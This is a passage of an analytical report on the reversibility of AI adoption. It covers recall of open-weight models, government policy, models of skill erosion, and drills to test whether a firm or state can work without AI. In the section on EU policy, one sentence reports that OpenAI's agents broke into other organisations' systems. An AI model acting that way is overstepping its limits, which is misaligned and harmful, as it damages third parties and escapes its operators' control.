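The lack of a recall can be an advantage for users. Unlike the customers who lost Fable 5 in June, a German firm running Kimi K3 on its own servers would keep its model even if Moonshot AI went bankrupt or was told by the Chinese government to stop serving foreigners. Tse and colleagues point out that local models also work without an internet connection and let organisations keep sensitive data on their own premises.

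To have this insurance, the firm has to download the model in advance, since the original page may disappear, as it did for Stable Diffusion users. It also needs suitable hardware and staff who can run the model, and it should test the model on its own work. If it normally uses a better hosted model, it can keep the local one in reserve and accept somewhat worse results during an emergency.

A firm that keeps a local copy of a model still faces several risks. Its own government can forbid it to use the model, and American users of Chinese models faced that possibility in 2026. Nobody can force a security fix onto every copy, so a firm that neglects updates may keep running a version with a known flaw. A local copy also doesn't help if the firm has to stop using language models altogether. A manager who feels protected by the copy might see less reason to keep staff who can do the work by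 hand.

Once other people hold copies of a model's weights, the developer can't withdraw the model if it proves dangerous, and a foreign government can't take it away from a hospital that uses it. For a model that translates documents or summarises meetings, this protection probably matters more than being able to recall the model. Recall matters more for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because a few copies in the wrong hands could do more harm than a supplier's bankruptcy.

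### Government policy in 2026

The American debate intensified after Kimi K3's debut. According to SiliconANGLE, the Commerce Department had considered in 2025 adding several Chinese AI companies to its Entity List, which would have required US companies to get a licence to use their models. In July 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. Days later, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies urged the government not to restrict open-weight models. Their letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), compares these models to the open-source software that supports most of the internet.

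Anthropic did not sign. Amodei agreed that open weights increase competition and give customers more control, but doubted the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He proposed tighter limits on selling chips to China, action against companies that train models on rival models' outputs, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models. These measures would apply mainly before a model's release, when control is still possible. Khawam similarly argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) that export controls can work only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control once they publish the weights.

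The European Union has an explicit power to recall AI models. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their market access and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). In September, after OpenAI's agents had broken into other organisations' systems, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

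Publishing the weights does not exempt a powerful model from the AI Act. The Act excuses openly licensed models from some paperwork, but not if they pose what it calls systemic risk. Providers of those models must test them, protect them against cyberattacks and report serious incidents, according to Tse and colleagues. A company that significantly changes a model's capabilities or risks can become a provider itself, so the Commission can hold it responsible for the new version.

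The provider of a hosted model can recall it by switching it off. The provider of an open-weight model can only delete its own download pages, warn users and ask them to stop. The Commission could achieve more with European businesses and hosting sites, because they have to obey EU law.

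## Mathematical models of adopting AI and going back

Nobody can make every user of an open-weight model stop using it, but people may voluntarily give up an AI tool if they see others doing better without it. In 2026, several researchers built mathematical models of when people would do this and when they would be stuck. In these models, giving up AI can be much harder than adopting it, even if nobody tries to prevent it. This is another case of hysteresis, caused by lost skill.

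### A profession that can choose

*Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) models a large group of people who all do the same kind of task. Freelance translators are a good example because no employer tells them how to work. A translator's unaided work is worth their skill, s, which runs from 0 for a complete novice to 1 for an expert. AI-assisted work is worth b, whoever does it.

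Skill grows towards 1 while a translator works unaided and shrinks towards 0 while they rely on AI. In Lambiotte's illustration, skills take about five weeks to adapt. Someone who has lost all their skill and then works unaided for t weeks would have:

s = 1 − e^(−t/5)

This gives a skill of 0.18 after one week, 0.63 after five and 0.86 after ten.

About once a week, each translator looks at a randomly chosen colleague. If the colleague works the other way, the translator may copy them:

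chance of copying = 0.5 + 0.4 × (colleague's earnings − own earnings)

Translators can see what a colleague earns, but they don't work out what they themselves would earn after switching. An AI user who switches to copy a successful expert starts with their own faded skill.

### Why going back is harder

If all the translators are experts and one tries AI, that translator earns b and the others each earn 1. AI therefore spreads only if b is greater than 1.

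Now suppose that everyone has relied on AI for so long that no skill is left, and one translator stops using it. This holdout earns almost nothing at first and gradually improves. Each week, they may give up or win over a colleague. The profession returns to unaided work only if the average holdout converts more than one colleague before giving up:

converts per holdout = (1 + 0.8 × (average skill − b)) ÷ (1 − 0.8 × (average skill − b))

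The average skill is the holdout's own skill, averaged over the whole time they hold out. In Lambiotte's equations, it is about 0.26 when b is 0.6, so each holdout wins 0.57 converts. A hundred holdouts are then replaced by 57, then 33, and soon none. When b is 0.2, each holdout wins about 1.3 converts and unaided work spreads. Each holdout wins exactly one convert when b is 0.32.

| Value of AI-assisted work (b) | If everyone starts as an expert | If everyone starts fully reliant on AI |
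|---|---|---|
| Below 0.32 | They keep working unaided | They return to unaided work |
| Between 0.32 and 1 | They keep working unaided | They keep using AI |
| Above 1 | They adopt AI | They keep using AI |

The lower threshold depends on how fast skills change compared with how often people would switch at random. This ratio is 0.4 for the translators. If it were 0.8, holdouts would regain more skill before giving up, and the threshold would rise to 0.49.

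Without skill loss, both thresholds would be 1. Skill loss lowers the threshold for going back but doesn't change the one for adopting AI, so it acts as what economists call a switching cost. Switching costs usually come from investment in equipment or training. In this model, adopting AI is free, and people lose income only when they stop using it, because they earn little until they have relearned the work.

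The speed of forgetting doesn't affect either threshold, because experts haven't started to forget and fully reliant people have no skill left to lose. The speed of relearning affects the lower threshold, so retraining courses would make a return easier. Tools that slow forgetting would only delay the point at which people get stuck.

The trap also depends on people being short-sighted. With b at 0.6, a holdout would earn more than an AI user after 4.6 weeks and would have made up the early losses after about 11 weeks, but the average holdout gives up after 1.6 weeks. Translators who could foresee this and had some savings might well persist, so the model probably overstates how hard it is to leave a tool that is worse than an expert. Lambiotte lists forward-looking decisions as a possible extension of the model.

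### A discount that lasts too long

People sometimes try a different way of working out of curiosity. Lambiotte models this by making 2% of the weekly decisions random, so a few translators are always using AI and a few are always working without it. This makes change easier in both directions, moving one threshold from 0.32 to 0.48 and the other from 1 to 0.82.

Suppose that AI-assisted work is worth 0.6 to a translator after paying for the subscription, and almost all translators work unaided. The supplier then temporarily offers a deep discount that raises the value to 1.2. Lambiotte ran 20 simulations for each length of the offer. When the offer lasted 15 weeks, the profession always went back to unaided work. When it lasted 16 weeks, the profession stayed with AI in 30% of the runs, and when it lasted 17 weeks, in all of them. Most translators then earned 0.6, although nearly all had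 earned close to 1 before the discount.

The five-week learning time is only an illustration. If skills took a year to adapt, and people reconsidered their habits correspondingly less often, the discount would have to last more than three years. Faster forgetting shortens how long the discount must last, to 11 weeks when translators forgot four times as fast.

### Equal averages, opposite outcomes

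Two professions can have the same number of AI users and the same average skill and still end up in opposite states. In this example, each profession has 1,000 translators, who are either experts (skill 1) or novices (skill 0). The outcomes follow from the boundary that Lambiotte fitted to simulations with b = 0.6.

| | Profession A | Profession B |
|---|---|---|
| Translators using AI | 700 | 700 |
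| Experts among the 300 who work unaided | 300 | 100 |
| Experts among the 700 who use AI | 300 | 500 |
| Average skill | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Final state | Everyone works unaided | Everyone uses AI |

In profession A, people who work unaided earn 1 on average, so colleagues copy them. In profession B, unaided workers earn only 0.33, so AI looks like the better choice. Profession B's other 500 experts do little to help because their skill fades while they use AI. Lambiotte calculates that a unit of skill influences the outcome about three times as much when its owner works unaided as when its owner uses AI.

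Average skill predicted the outcome correctly in 86% of the simulations that began with 70% of people using AI. A calculation that tracked AI users and non-users separately, and included the spread of skill among non-users, was correct in 97%. An employer that tests all its staff and reports only one average could therefore miss the most important figure, the skill of the people still working without AI.

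Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026) independently built a similar model in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*. In their model, AI-assisted work loses value as more people use AI and their output becomes more alike, which restrains adoption. If suppliers make AI output more varied, this restraint weakens. In one example, the threshold for going back then falls from 0.79 to 0.65, while the threshold for adopting AI barely changes.

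Frigerio and colleagues also found that a profession is less likely to get stuck when people keep the same way of working for a long time, because those who work unaided stay skilled. But the profession then splits into experts and people who depend on AI. It could go back to working without AI more easily, although only the experts would have the skill to do the work on the first day.

### The claimed threshold at 0.85

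*The enrichment paradox*, by Park, Kim and Han, simulates 100 people over 200 time steps with AI of varying capability, on a scale where 1 is full human competence. Average human capability stayed above 0.80 when AI was below 0.80, but it was 0.59 with AI at 0.85 and 0.16 with AI at 0.90. The paper puts the critical threshold for AI capability at about 0.85.

The equations behind the simulation have no threshold at that point. In them, as in Lambiotte's model, a population of experts keeps working unaided as long as the AI's capability is below 1. Random fluctuations in the simulation produce the lower figure, much as a few random decisions lowered Lambiotte's adoption threshold to 0.82. The simulated people also start with a capability of about 0.8, so any AI slightly better than that attracts work from the beginning, which may partly explain why the collapse appears where it does.

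Park, Kim and Han placed real systems on the scale by dividing AI scores by expert scores on four tests of general knowledge, programming, medicine and law. GPT-4 averaged 0.86 in March 2023, or 0.83 if its disputed bar exam result is corrected, so whether it had crossed the threshold depends on a single exam. Exam scores also don't measure how much AI-assisted work is worth in a job.

The calibration is thin. Park, Kim and Han estimated how fast people forget in four fields, using one figure for each. For colonoscopy, they used the fall in the Polish doctors' detection rate, which was 21% over 12 weeks:

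forgetting rate = −ln(1 − 0.21) ÷ 12 ≈ 0.02 a week

A model with one adjustable number can always be made to match one measurement, so the match doesn't test the model. The calculation also treats the entire Polish decline as lost skill, which the later colonoscopy studies make doubtful. For satellite navigation, the paper converts a correlation between GPS use and declining memory into a 30% loss, but a correlation doesn't show how large a loss is.

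Park, Kim and Han had more data on school mathematics, with 102 results from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, and the model fitted these closely. But the technology was the internet, not AI, and they took its spread from statistics instead of predicting it with the model. The fit therefore didn't test the feedback between skill and reliance, which produces the threshold. They accept that the threshold is a hypothesis derived from the model and that nobody has observed it.

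### Would recovery take centuries?

Park, Kim and Han also write that a society that delegated its work to AI for a decade would need centuries of practice without it to recover. Their figures for the recovery time are inconsistent, with one passage giving 77.8 time units and another about 2,000.

Solving the model's equation with the paper's standard settings gives about 92 units of time for people with no skill to reach half of full capability. Losing half takes about 23 units under complete reliance, so recovery is roughly four times slower than loss. The paper doesn't specify the unit, so the claim of centuries has no support. If a unit is a week, 92 units is less than two years, and if a unit is a year, 92 units is still less than a century. The Finnish accountants were clearly improving after about two years, and relearning how to make Fogbank took about two and a half.

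Recovery is slow in Park, Kim and Han's model because people learn in proportion to the skill they already have. In Lambiotte's model, beginners learn fastest. With the same learning rate, a beginner would reach half skill in 14 units of time instead of 92. Lambiotte's assumption seems more realistic for a novice with a good teacher, and Park, Kim and Han's for a society where nobody can teach the work any more.

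### Looking for warning signs

Systems close to a tipping point often fluctuate more and take longer to recover from small disturbances. Park, Kim and Han suggest watching for both signs in measurements of skill. For instance, an organisation could switch its AI off for a day every few months and record how long staff take to reach their usual unaided speed. If that time kept growing, the organisation would have reason to worry.

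A widening spread of test scores would be harder to interpret, because in the model by Frigerio and colleagues the spread also grows when people keep to their habits, and those habits make the group less likely to get stuck. If AI improves quickly, people may pass the threshold before a few quarterly tests reveal a trend.

*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models a single learner who delegates more whenever AI does better than they do. In one example, the learner and the AI both have a skill of 0.5. A learner who starts by delegating less than a third of their tasks eventually becomes an expert, while one who starts by delegating more ends up with no skill. Better AI lowers this threshold and makes the early gains last longer, so the learner's results can look good for years while their skill disappears. Huang and Vishnoi propose estimating the threshold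 from the share of tasks people delegate and their scores on occasional tasks done alone. They haven't calibrated the model to any real job, so the one-third figure is not a guideline.

In *Competitive and Complementary Tools*, Krakauer (2026) reviews research on pilots, GPS users and others, and acknowledges that the evidence that people get stuck in this way is still indirect. Krakauer's model predicts that skill collapses when a tool becomes available often enough, and returns only when the tool is much less available. Krakauer proposes testing this by gradually increasing the same people's access to a tool and then gradually reducing it. If their skill came back at the level of access where it had been lost, there would be no hysteresis.

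### What the models leave out

The translators in Lambiotte's model have no employer. *The Capability Transfer* extends a model by Caosun and Aral in which a manager decides how much AI a worker uses and may rationally give up long-term skill for short-term output. Managers contributed to the loss of skill at the Finnish accounting firm too, but a manager can also order staff to practise, which no one in Lambiotte's model can do. Lambiotte's model also leaves out retirement, the need to train juniors as replacements, and legal requirements to stay competent, such as those for pilots.

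In the model, every task is also the same, and AI is equally useful to experts and novices. When Lambiotte instead lets the user's own skill improve AI-assisted work, the range of b in which people can get stuck becomes much narrower, because users then have a reason to stay skilled.

In the model, the value of AI-assisted work, b, doesn't depend on how dependent people are on AI, although a supplier could exploit that dependence. In the first version, once all the translators rely on AI, the supplier could raise its price until b fell almost to 0.32 without starting a return to unaided work. *Burning the Bridge* (2026), an economic model of AI agents, includes this kind of pressure by making a country's future capability depend on how much of the work its people still do, and linking that capability to the price of renewing the AI contract.

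The most important omission from Lambiotte's model is a planned withdrawal. In the model, people go back to working without AI only by copying individual holdouts, who tend to give up. With b at 0.6, this return would never happen by itself. But suppose a professional body told a tenth of the translators to stop using AI for five weeks, then the next tenth, and so on. Each group's skill would reach 0.63 in its five weeks, so its members would have no reason to resume using AI. The whole change would take 50 weeks, and the profession's output would never fall by more than a tenth.

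### If AI stays better than any expert

A planned return is harder to justify when b stays above 1, because even a fully retrained expert then earns less than a novice with AI. Patience and savings no longer help. No individual gains by going back, and people copying one another will never restore unaided work. Only a collective decision by an employer, a profession or a government could restore it.

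If b is 1.5, a profession that gives up AI loses a third of its output, even after everyone has regained their full skill. The main reason to accept this loss would be the risk of having to stop using AI suddenly, but individuals have little incentive to protect everyone else from that risk.

Keeping only part of the profession in practice would reduce output much less. If a tenth of the translators worked unaided, average output would fall from 1.5 to 1.45, or about 3%. If the AI then had to be switched off, the profession could still produce an average of 0.1 per person on the first day, instead of nothing, and those translators could teach the rest. Somebody would have to pay them to stay off AI or require them to, because each could earn 50% more by using it.

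## How to test whether a firm, sector or state could still withdraw

A profession that keeps a tenth of its members working without AI still has to find out whether that is enough. The ten cases above suggest what to check.

| Case | What ran short | How it showed | Restoration time | Costly or impossible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | Practice at navigating and diagnosing faults | Simulator tests, accidents | Unknown | Crews rehearse it for one flight; untested for the whole industry |
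| GPS | Loran masts, some older skills | Local jamming, cost estimates | Over six years for Britain's eLoran | Costly with years of notice, perhaps impossible overnight |
| Copper phone network | Parts, engineers, exchanges | Rising faults, failed alarms | No known way back nationwide | Practically impossible, though batteries could restore most of the protection |
| Fogbank | Staff, records, main plant | Faulty batches at the restart | About eight years | Costly |
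| Synthetic fertilizer | Organic nitrogen | Rice yields fell by a quarter to a third | Four years would replace half the nitrogen for rice | Practically impossible overnight, costly in part |
| Finnish accounting software | Skill at fixed-asset accounts | Questions from clients and the tax agency | About two years to clear improvement | Costly |
| Short losses of AI tools | Possibly skill, certainly convenience | Fewer adenomas found, less code written | Unknown, because the AI came back | Possible, with slower or worse work |
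| Claude at the Pentagon | A second approved model | An order to drop the supplier | About seven months | Costly supplier swap; non-AI work untested |
| Junior hiring | Future experts | Payroll records | As long as training takes | Not yet tested |
| Open-weight models | Control over copies | Copies reappeared after takedowns | None | Strictly impossible everywhere, costly for one lawful user |

In most of these cases, the quality of the service gave little sign that the fallback was being lost. Flights became safer and tax reports were correct. People discovered the loss when they tried to manage without the technology, or when researchers ran an experiment. Several organizations had also overlooked something they needed. Nobody had recorded the impurity Fogbank needed, the Finnish accountants left a vital step off their list of features, and phone companies had no complete list of alarm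 users. An audit that checked only known items would probably have missed all three.

Whether an organisation could withdraw a system depends on both how much skill it has lost and how much time it has to recover that skill. The accounting firm and the Fogbank team both needed about two years or more to relearn their work and could wait that long, but the Air France crew had only four minutes and 23 seconds.

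These cases are well known partly because something went wrong, so they can't show how often fallbacks survive.

### The test in seven steps

Financial regulators have already worked out parts of a suitable test. Some of the details below come from *Operational resilience*, in which the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) sets out what it expects of British banks and insurers.

1. Name the service and its minimum level. "Handle claims" is too vague to test, while "decide 4,000 claims a day, with no more than 2% wrong" is something an office can fail to do. The minimum has to hold at the busiest time of year as well as in a quiet week.
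2. Map where AI sits in the service. Shelby points out that AI often arrives inside a bought product or a team's own workflow, so the firm's register doesn't list it. The map should include the tools people would fall back on, because a document search that runs on AI would stop too.
3. Choose which withdrawal to test. It may involve one supplier or all AI, and it may be sudden or staged. The Pentagon, for example, has tried only the staged loss of one supplier.
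4. Run a drill in which people do the work without AI.
5. Work out the restoration time from the results of the drill and the speed at which the organisation can add people or equipment.
6. Compare it with the tolerable outage. Managers should fix the tolerable outage before the drill, or a bad result may tempt them to stretch it. For a staged withdrawal, they also need to estimate how long the AI can safely keep running.
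7. Classify the result. If the fallback reaches the minimum within the tolerable outage, the organisation can withdraw the AI suddenly. If it can't, withdrawal is costly or practically impossible, depending on whether any affordable plan would maintain the minimum.

### A claims office

A hypothetical insurer's office clears 10,000 claims a day with AI and wants to test a return to non-AI work. Claimants could manage if it cleared only the 4,000 most urgent claims a day, and they could tolerate fewer than that for two months. Sixty of the staff are trained to decide claims without AI, and the office can train another 28 people a month.

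The office's written plan is based on each person clearing 40 claims a day, the usual rate before the office adopted the AI. At that rate, the sixty people would clear 2,400 claims a day. Reaching the minimum of 4,000 would take 100 people, and the office could train the other 40 in about six weeks. According to the plan, the office could switch the AI off tomorrow and be back at its minimum in time.

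In the drill, each person clears only 20 claims a day, so the fallback covers 1,200. The office needs 200 people, and the calculation becomes:

restoration time = (minimum service ÷ claims per person − trained staff) ÷ people trained per month

restoration time = (4,000 ÷ 20 − 60) ÷ 28 = 5 months

Five months is far longer than the two months claimants can tolerate, so a sudden withdrawal would fail. At 20 working days a month, the office would fall a total of 168,000 claims short of even its minimum before it caught up. The true figure would be higher, because some of the sixty would have to stop clearing claims to teach.

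A staged withdrawal avoids this and is possible, though expensive, if the AI can run under close watch for five more months. The AI would clear the claims while experienced staff train the newcomers. At £3,000 a month each, the newcomers' wages would total £1.26 million over the five months, then £420,000 a month for as long as the office worked without AI.

The minimum might rise above 4,000 over time, though, because claimants may accept a level of service for a few months that they would find intolerable for a year. The office would be setting aside 6,000 less urgent claims a day, so 600,000 people would be waiting after 100 working days.

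We assume that 14 of the sixty do all the teaching and that each can train two newcomers a month. The next table shows how the result changes when we vary these and a few other conditions one at a time.

| Change | Restoration time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 months | Sudden withdrawal fails, staged withdrawal is costly |
| Half the trainers leave | 10½ months | Costly, if the AI can run for long enough |
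| The minimum doubles to 8,000 | About 12 months | Costly, if the AI can run for long enough |
| 15% of the clerks quit every month | Never reaches 200 people | Practically impossible unless fewer quit |
| All the trainers leave | No end date | Practically impossible without outside teachers |
| The AI must stop within a month | 5 months | Practically impossible without borrowed staff |

Losing the trainers cuts the fallback from 1,200 claims a day to 920 and leaves the office unable to expand it. A manager who tracked only how many claims the staff could clear by hand would see just the modest drop in output.

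High turnover has a similar effect. If 15% of the clerks leave each month and 28 join, the workforce levels off at about 187 (28 ÷ 0.15), however long the office keeps training. Turnover may well be high among clerks who have watched AI do the job in seconds.

### Running a drill without causing an outage

The PRA lets firms choose between paper assessments, simulations and tests on live systems, and warns that a test should not create a material risk of disruption. The claims office could test its staff in stages, starting with old claims whose correct outcomes are on file. One team would then decide a small share of live claims by hand, with the AI checking the decisions afterwards. The office would move to the last stage only if the error rate stayed acceptable. All sixty staff would then work without AI for a week in a quiet season, while the AI cleared the claims they couldn't reach.

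To pass, the office has to process claims accurately as well as quickly. Under the PRA's rules, a service that keeps running with unreliable data is outside its tolerance, so an office that handled 20 claims a day but got one in ten wrong would not be credited with 20. The office also has to switch off the AI in its email and search tools, or it will be testing a mixture of people and AI.

A drill can make the fallback look better than it is:

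- Managers send their best people. Choosing the participants by lot avoids this.
- Staff leave the hard cases until the AI comes back, as some of the South Korean participants did with their work. A random selection of claims, with nothing held over, prevents it.
- Everyone knows what is coming. French accident investigators found this problem in pilots' simulator training, and an unannounced date would reduce it.

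A one-day test can also raise a false alarm, because people are slowest on their first day, when they are still hunting for forms and passwords. If the sixty sped up from 20 claims a day each to 30 by the third week, the office would need 134 people, and the restoration time would fall from five months to about two and a half. That is still over the two-month limit, but a few extra trainers could bring it under. Daily results over several weeks are much more useful than a single day's total.

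Small drills are also imprecise. If only twelve clerks took part, and their rates typically differed from the average by six claims a day, the true average could easily be anywhere from about 16.5 to 23.5 claims a day. The restoration time would then be between 4 and 6.5 months. If the result is surprising, the office should repeat the drill before hiring 140 people because of it.

A week's drill for all sixty staff would take 300 working days, or about £45,000 in wages. It would also give them practice, which slows the loss of skill. In other services, the main drawback of a drill is the risk to the people they serve. A hospital that switched off its colonoscopy AI for a drill might miss adenomas that the AI would have detected. It could use recorded examinations for most of the testing, but not to test how well a doctor moves the camera.

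The PRA also wants firms to test scenarios in which they expect to fail, because managers need to know where the limits are. The claims office already knows that it would fail if its AI were suddenly withdrawn. A rehearsal could still show what would go wrong first, which might be as easy to fix as a missing form.

### What financial rules already require

The PRA requires British banks and insurers to include a length of time in the impact tolerances they set for their important services, and allows them to include a volume as well. For example, a firm might decide that a service must not fall below a certain percentage of its normal capacity for longer than a set period, which combines a minimum service with a tolerable outage. Firms have to assume that the disruption has already happened, whatever its cause or likelihood, and list the people, technology and other resources behind each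 service. Since the end of March 2025, they have had to be able to stay within their tolerances in severe but plausible conditions.

Firms choose their own test conditions, so a bank could rehearse the loss of one AI supplier every year and never the loss of all AI.

A separate set of British rules covers "critical third parties", suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system. The Bank of England, the PRA and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) began overseeing the first four on 13 July 2026, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). The four are Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's European cloud businesses and Oracle's British company. The regulators will check how resilient these suppliers' services are, which may make outages less likely but doesn't give banks more staff who can keep working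 during one. Banks remain responsible for their own contingency plans.

OpenAI and Anthropic were not among the four. A parliamentary committee had urged the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, the Bank's deputy governor, Breeden (2026), replied that an AI provider could qualify if its failure would endanger financial stability. Breeden added that the Bank was adding AI scenarios to its operational tests of the sector. The Bank could include the loss of all AI in those tests.

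The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, focuses on leaving a supplier. Financial firms must have a documented and sufficiently tested exit plan for every technology service that supports a critical or important function, and must identify another provider or a way to bring the work in-house. Contracts must include a transition period during which the old supplier keeps the service running. DORA sets no universal deadline for completing an exit. RegTech Analyst's *How DORA redefines ICT exit planning for financial firms* suggests judging a plan by whether the firm could leave without exceeding the function's recovery tolerance.

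KPMG's *OSIs update for 2026* reports that supervisors' on-site inspections in Spain, Germany, Belgium and Greece increasingly examine whether firms' arrangements, including exit strategies, work in practice.

DORA's transition period would help in a commercial dispute by giving the firm time to withdraw in stages. It would help much less if the supplier had gone bankrupt or a government had ordered it to stop at once, as happened with Fable 5. A firm can also meet the requirement by moving to another AI model or to one on its own servers, so DORA mainly tests whether the firm can change suppliers.

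### Shelby's four tiers

Shelby's framework, published in July 2026, applies these existing rules to AI. Under it, a firm maps its AI dependencies to its important services, then sorts the dependencies by how critical they are and how easily it could replace them.

| Tier | Criticality | What the firm has without the AI | What Shelby recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | No viable fallback | Exit planning, board attention and work to create an alternative |
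| 2 | High | Another supplier, or a reduced or manual service | Set a tolerance and rehearse the fallback |
| 3 | Low | No viable fallback | Contain the dependency and watch for growing importance |
| 4 | Low | Another supplier | Ordinary monitoring |

Shelby's strictest rule is that "a fallback that is documented but not resourced is not a control". On paper, the claims office would be in Tier 2 because it has sixty trained staff and a plan. But the drill showed that its manual service can't reach the minimum in time, so it belongs in Tier 1 for a sudden withdrawal.

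Under the framework, firms should also decide in advance how many errors they will accept. A failing AI model often keeps answering on time while its answers get worse, so a monitor that checks only whether the system is running won't detect the failure. Restoration time is counted from the order to withdraw, so it excludes the earlier period when wrong decisions were already causing harm. If an office takes a month to notice those errors, its customers will have less patience left for the restoration.

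Tier 2 groups together firms with very different protection. A bank with two AI suppliers and no analysts is in the same tier as a bank with one supplier and a practised team of analysts. If all the leading models shared a flaw, only the second bank could carry on. A firm can fix this by classifying each dependency twice, once for the loss of its supplier and once for the loss of all AI.

Shelby accepts that the tiers are qualitative and suggests a numerical score based on the time and effort a replacement would take. A drill would provide the time component by measuring how long restoration takes.

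### How many organisations test

Few organisations seem to rehearse even switching AI off. ISACA, a professional association for IT audit and security staff, polled more than 3,400 people in those fields. In early results released in March (ISACA, 2026), 32% thought they could halt an AI system within an hour of a security incident, 7% thought it would take longer and 56% didn't know. Only 12% said their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI and tested it regularly, according to *The AI Security Gap* (ISACA, 2026). Some of the 56% may work for organisations that have such a process, since an auditor or privacy specialist might never have seen it. But a process that staff haven't heard of may not work well in an emergency.

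These answers concern only stopping the AI, not serving people without it.

In Databarracks' *Data Health Check 2026* (2026), a survey by a company that sells backup and recovery services, 56% of the British organisations surveyed said they had tested whether they could operate after losing all their IT. Databarracks warns that organisations probably define such a test differently. An organisation that passed by restoring its computers from backups would have restored its AI too, so the test would not have shown whether it could work without AI.

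Other answers to the same survey suggest that many tests are limited. Half of the organisations had exercised their business continuity plan in the past year. In their latest test or real incident, 27% took longer than their target to recover. Among those "very confident" that they could respond to a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment, 57% had not tested recovery from a cyberattack in the past year.

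### From one firm to a sector

A sector can fail the test even if every firm in it passes, partly because firms share suppliers. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that three quarters of the firms surveyed already used AI. The law firm CMS's *BoE/FCA* reports that the three largest suppliers made up 44% of the model providers that firms named, and 73% of the cloud providers. These figures suggest that a problem at one supplier could send many firms to their fallbacks on the same day, though they are two years old and the Bank planned a new survey for 2026.

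Those firms might then look for the same people. Suppose ten claims offices like the one above each plan to fill their 140 extra posts from an agency that has 150 experienced clerks on its books. A test of any one office alone would show it back at its minimum within days. If all ten lost their AI together, they would need 1,400 clerks, but the agency could supply only 150, or 15 per office. Each office would then have 75 people and need another 125, who would take four and a half months to train. Firms can also double count retired staff, consultants and security reviewers in this way.

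A regulator could check, without a live drill, whether firms' combined plans for working without AI require more people than there are. It could ask each firm where its extra staff would come from, add up the answers and compare the total with the number of people who could do the work. A single firm can't check this because it doesn't know what the others are planning.

DORA requires firms to keep a register of their technology contracts. European authorities used those registers to identify critical providers (ESMA, *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers*, 2025). They designated 19 (TLT, *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*). A similar register of fallbacks could record how many people at each firm have passed a drill, how many of them can teach, and which outside sources of staff the firm is counting on.

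If the flaw were mild enough, the regulator could also spread out the demand for the agency's clerks by letting five of the ten offices withdraw their AI first. Those five would share the clerks while the other five kept using their AI under supervision and trained their own staff.

### From a sector to a state

A state has to consider services that depend on one another. Imagine a benefits agency that could return to paper files within three days. It also needs the banks, which would take four days to process payments without AI, and an identity-checking service that would take six. Even if all three start work at once, the agency can't pay anyone until the slowest is ready:

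restoration time = the longest of 3, 4 and 6 days = 6 days

If claimants can go without money for only five days, the agency fails the test, although it would have passed one that covered only its own staff and files. Spending more on the agency wouldn't help, so the government would have to speed up the identity checks or find a way to pay people without them.

Some dependencies are circular. The identity service may need the phone network, whose engineers may need the identity service to log in to their equipment. Neither can restart first unless one of them can work alone. Power grids have the same problem after a total blackout, so grid operators pay some power stations to be able to start without outside electricity. A government could look for circular dependencies by asking each essential service what it would need on its first day without AI, then tracing those needs from one service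 to the next until the chain ends or returns to a service already on it.

The PRA accepts that some firms could not stay within their tolerances if power, transport or telecommunications failed. A bank can reasonably leave that problem to the government, which has to deal with it itself.

Unlike a firm, a state can also move trained people between organisations, suspend legal deadlines and decide which services get scarce staff first. These powers make more withdrawals possible, but they don't create skilled people. A plan to lend the same 500 civil servants to the tax office, the benefits agency and the border force has the same flaw as the ten claims offices.

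### When to go without a fallback

The claims office could protect itself against a sudden withdrawal of AI by keeping 140 extra clerks in practice all year, at a cost of about £5 million. If a sudden withdrawal would otherwise cost the office £50 million, and the clerks would prevent that entire loss, employing them would be worthwhile only if the yearly chance of a withdrawal were above 10%, so most managers would reasonably decide against it.

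Protecting the staged withdrawal is much cheaper. Giving the 14 trainers one day a week of claims work without AI would cost about £110,000 a year and would keep the people any recovery depends on. The office could also keep a simple non-AI program that pays the 2,000 most routine claims each day. Staff would then have to clear only the other 2,000, which takes 100 people instead of 200, and the restoration time would fall to about six weeks. That is within the two months claimants can tolerate, so even a sudden withdrawal would succeed.

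The £50 million covers only the insurer's own losses. If that figure leaves out families who can't repair their homes while they wait, the office will buy too little protection, just as phone companies buy too little protection against the loss of GPS.

Even where the work can't wait for a rebuild, going without a fallback can make sense if using it would do more harm than pausing the work. The PRA recognises that suspending a service is sometimes better than continuing it, such as when a firm can't trust the data the service relies on. Similarly, a clinic might do better to postpone routine scans for a week than to have them read by people who have lost the skill.

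Directors who accept the risk of running an AI system without a fallback should record why and set a date to review the decision. Shelby warns that a minor AI system with no fallback can gradually move into critical services. For example, a chatbot that a hospital bought to give out visiting hours could be deciding two years later which callers speak to a nurse.
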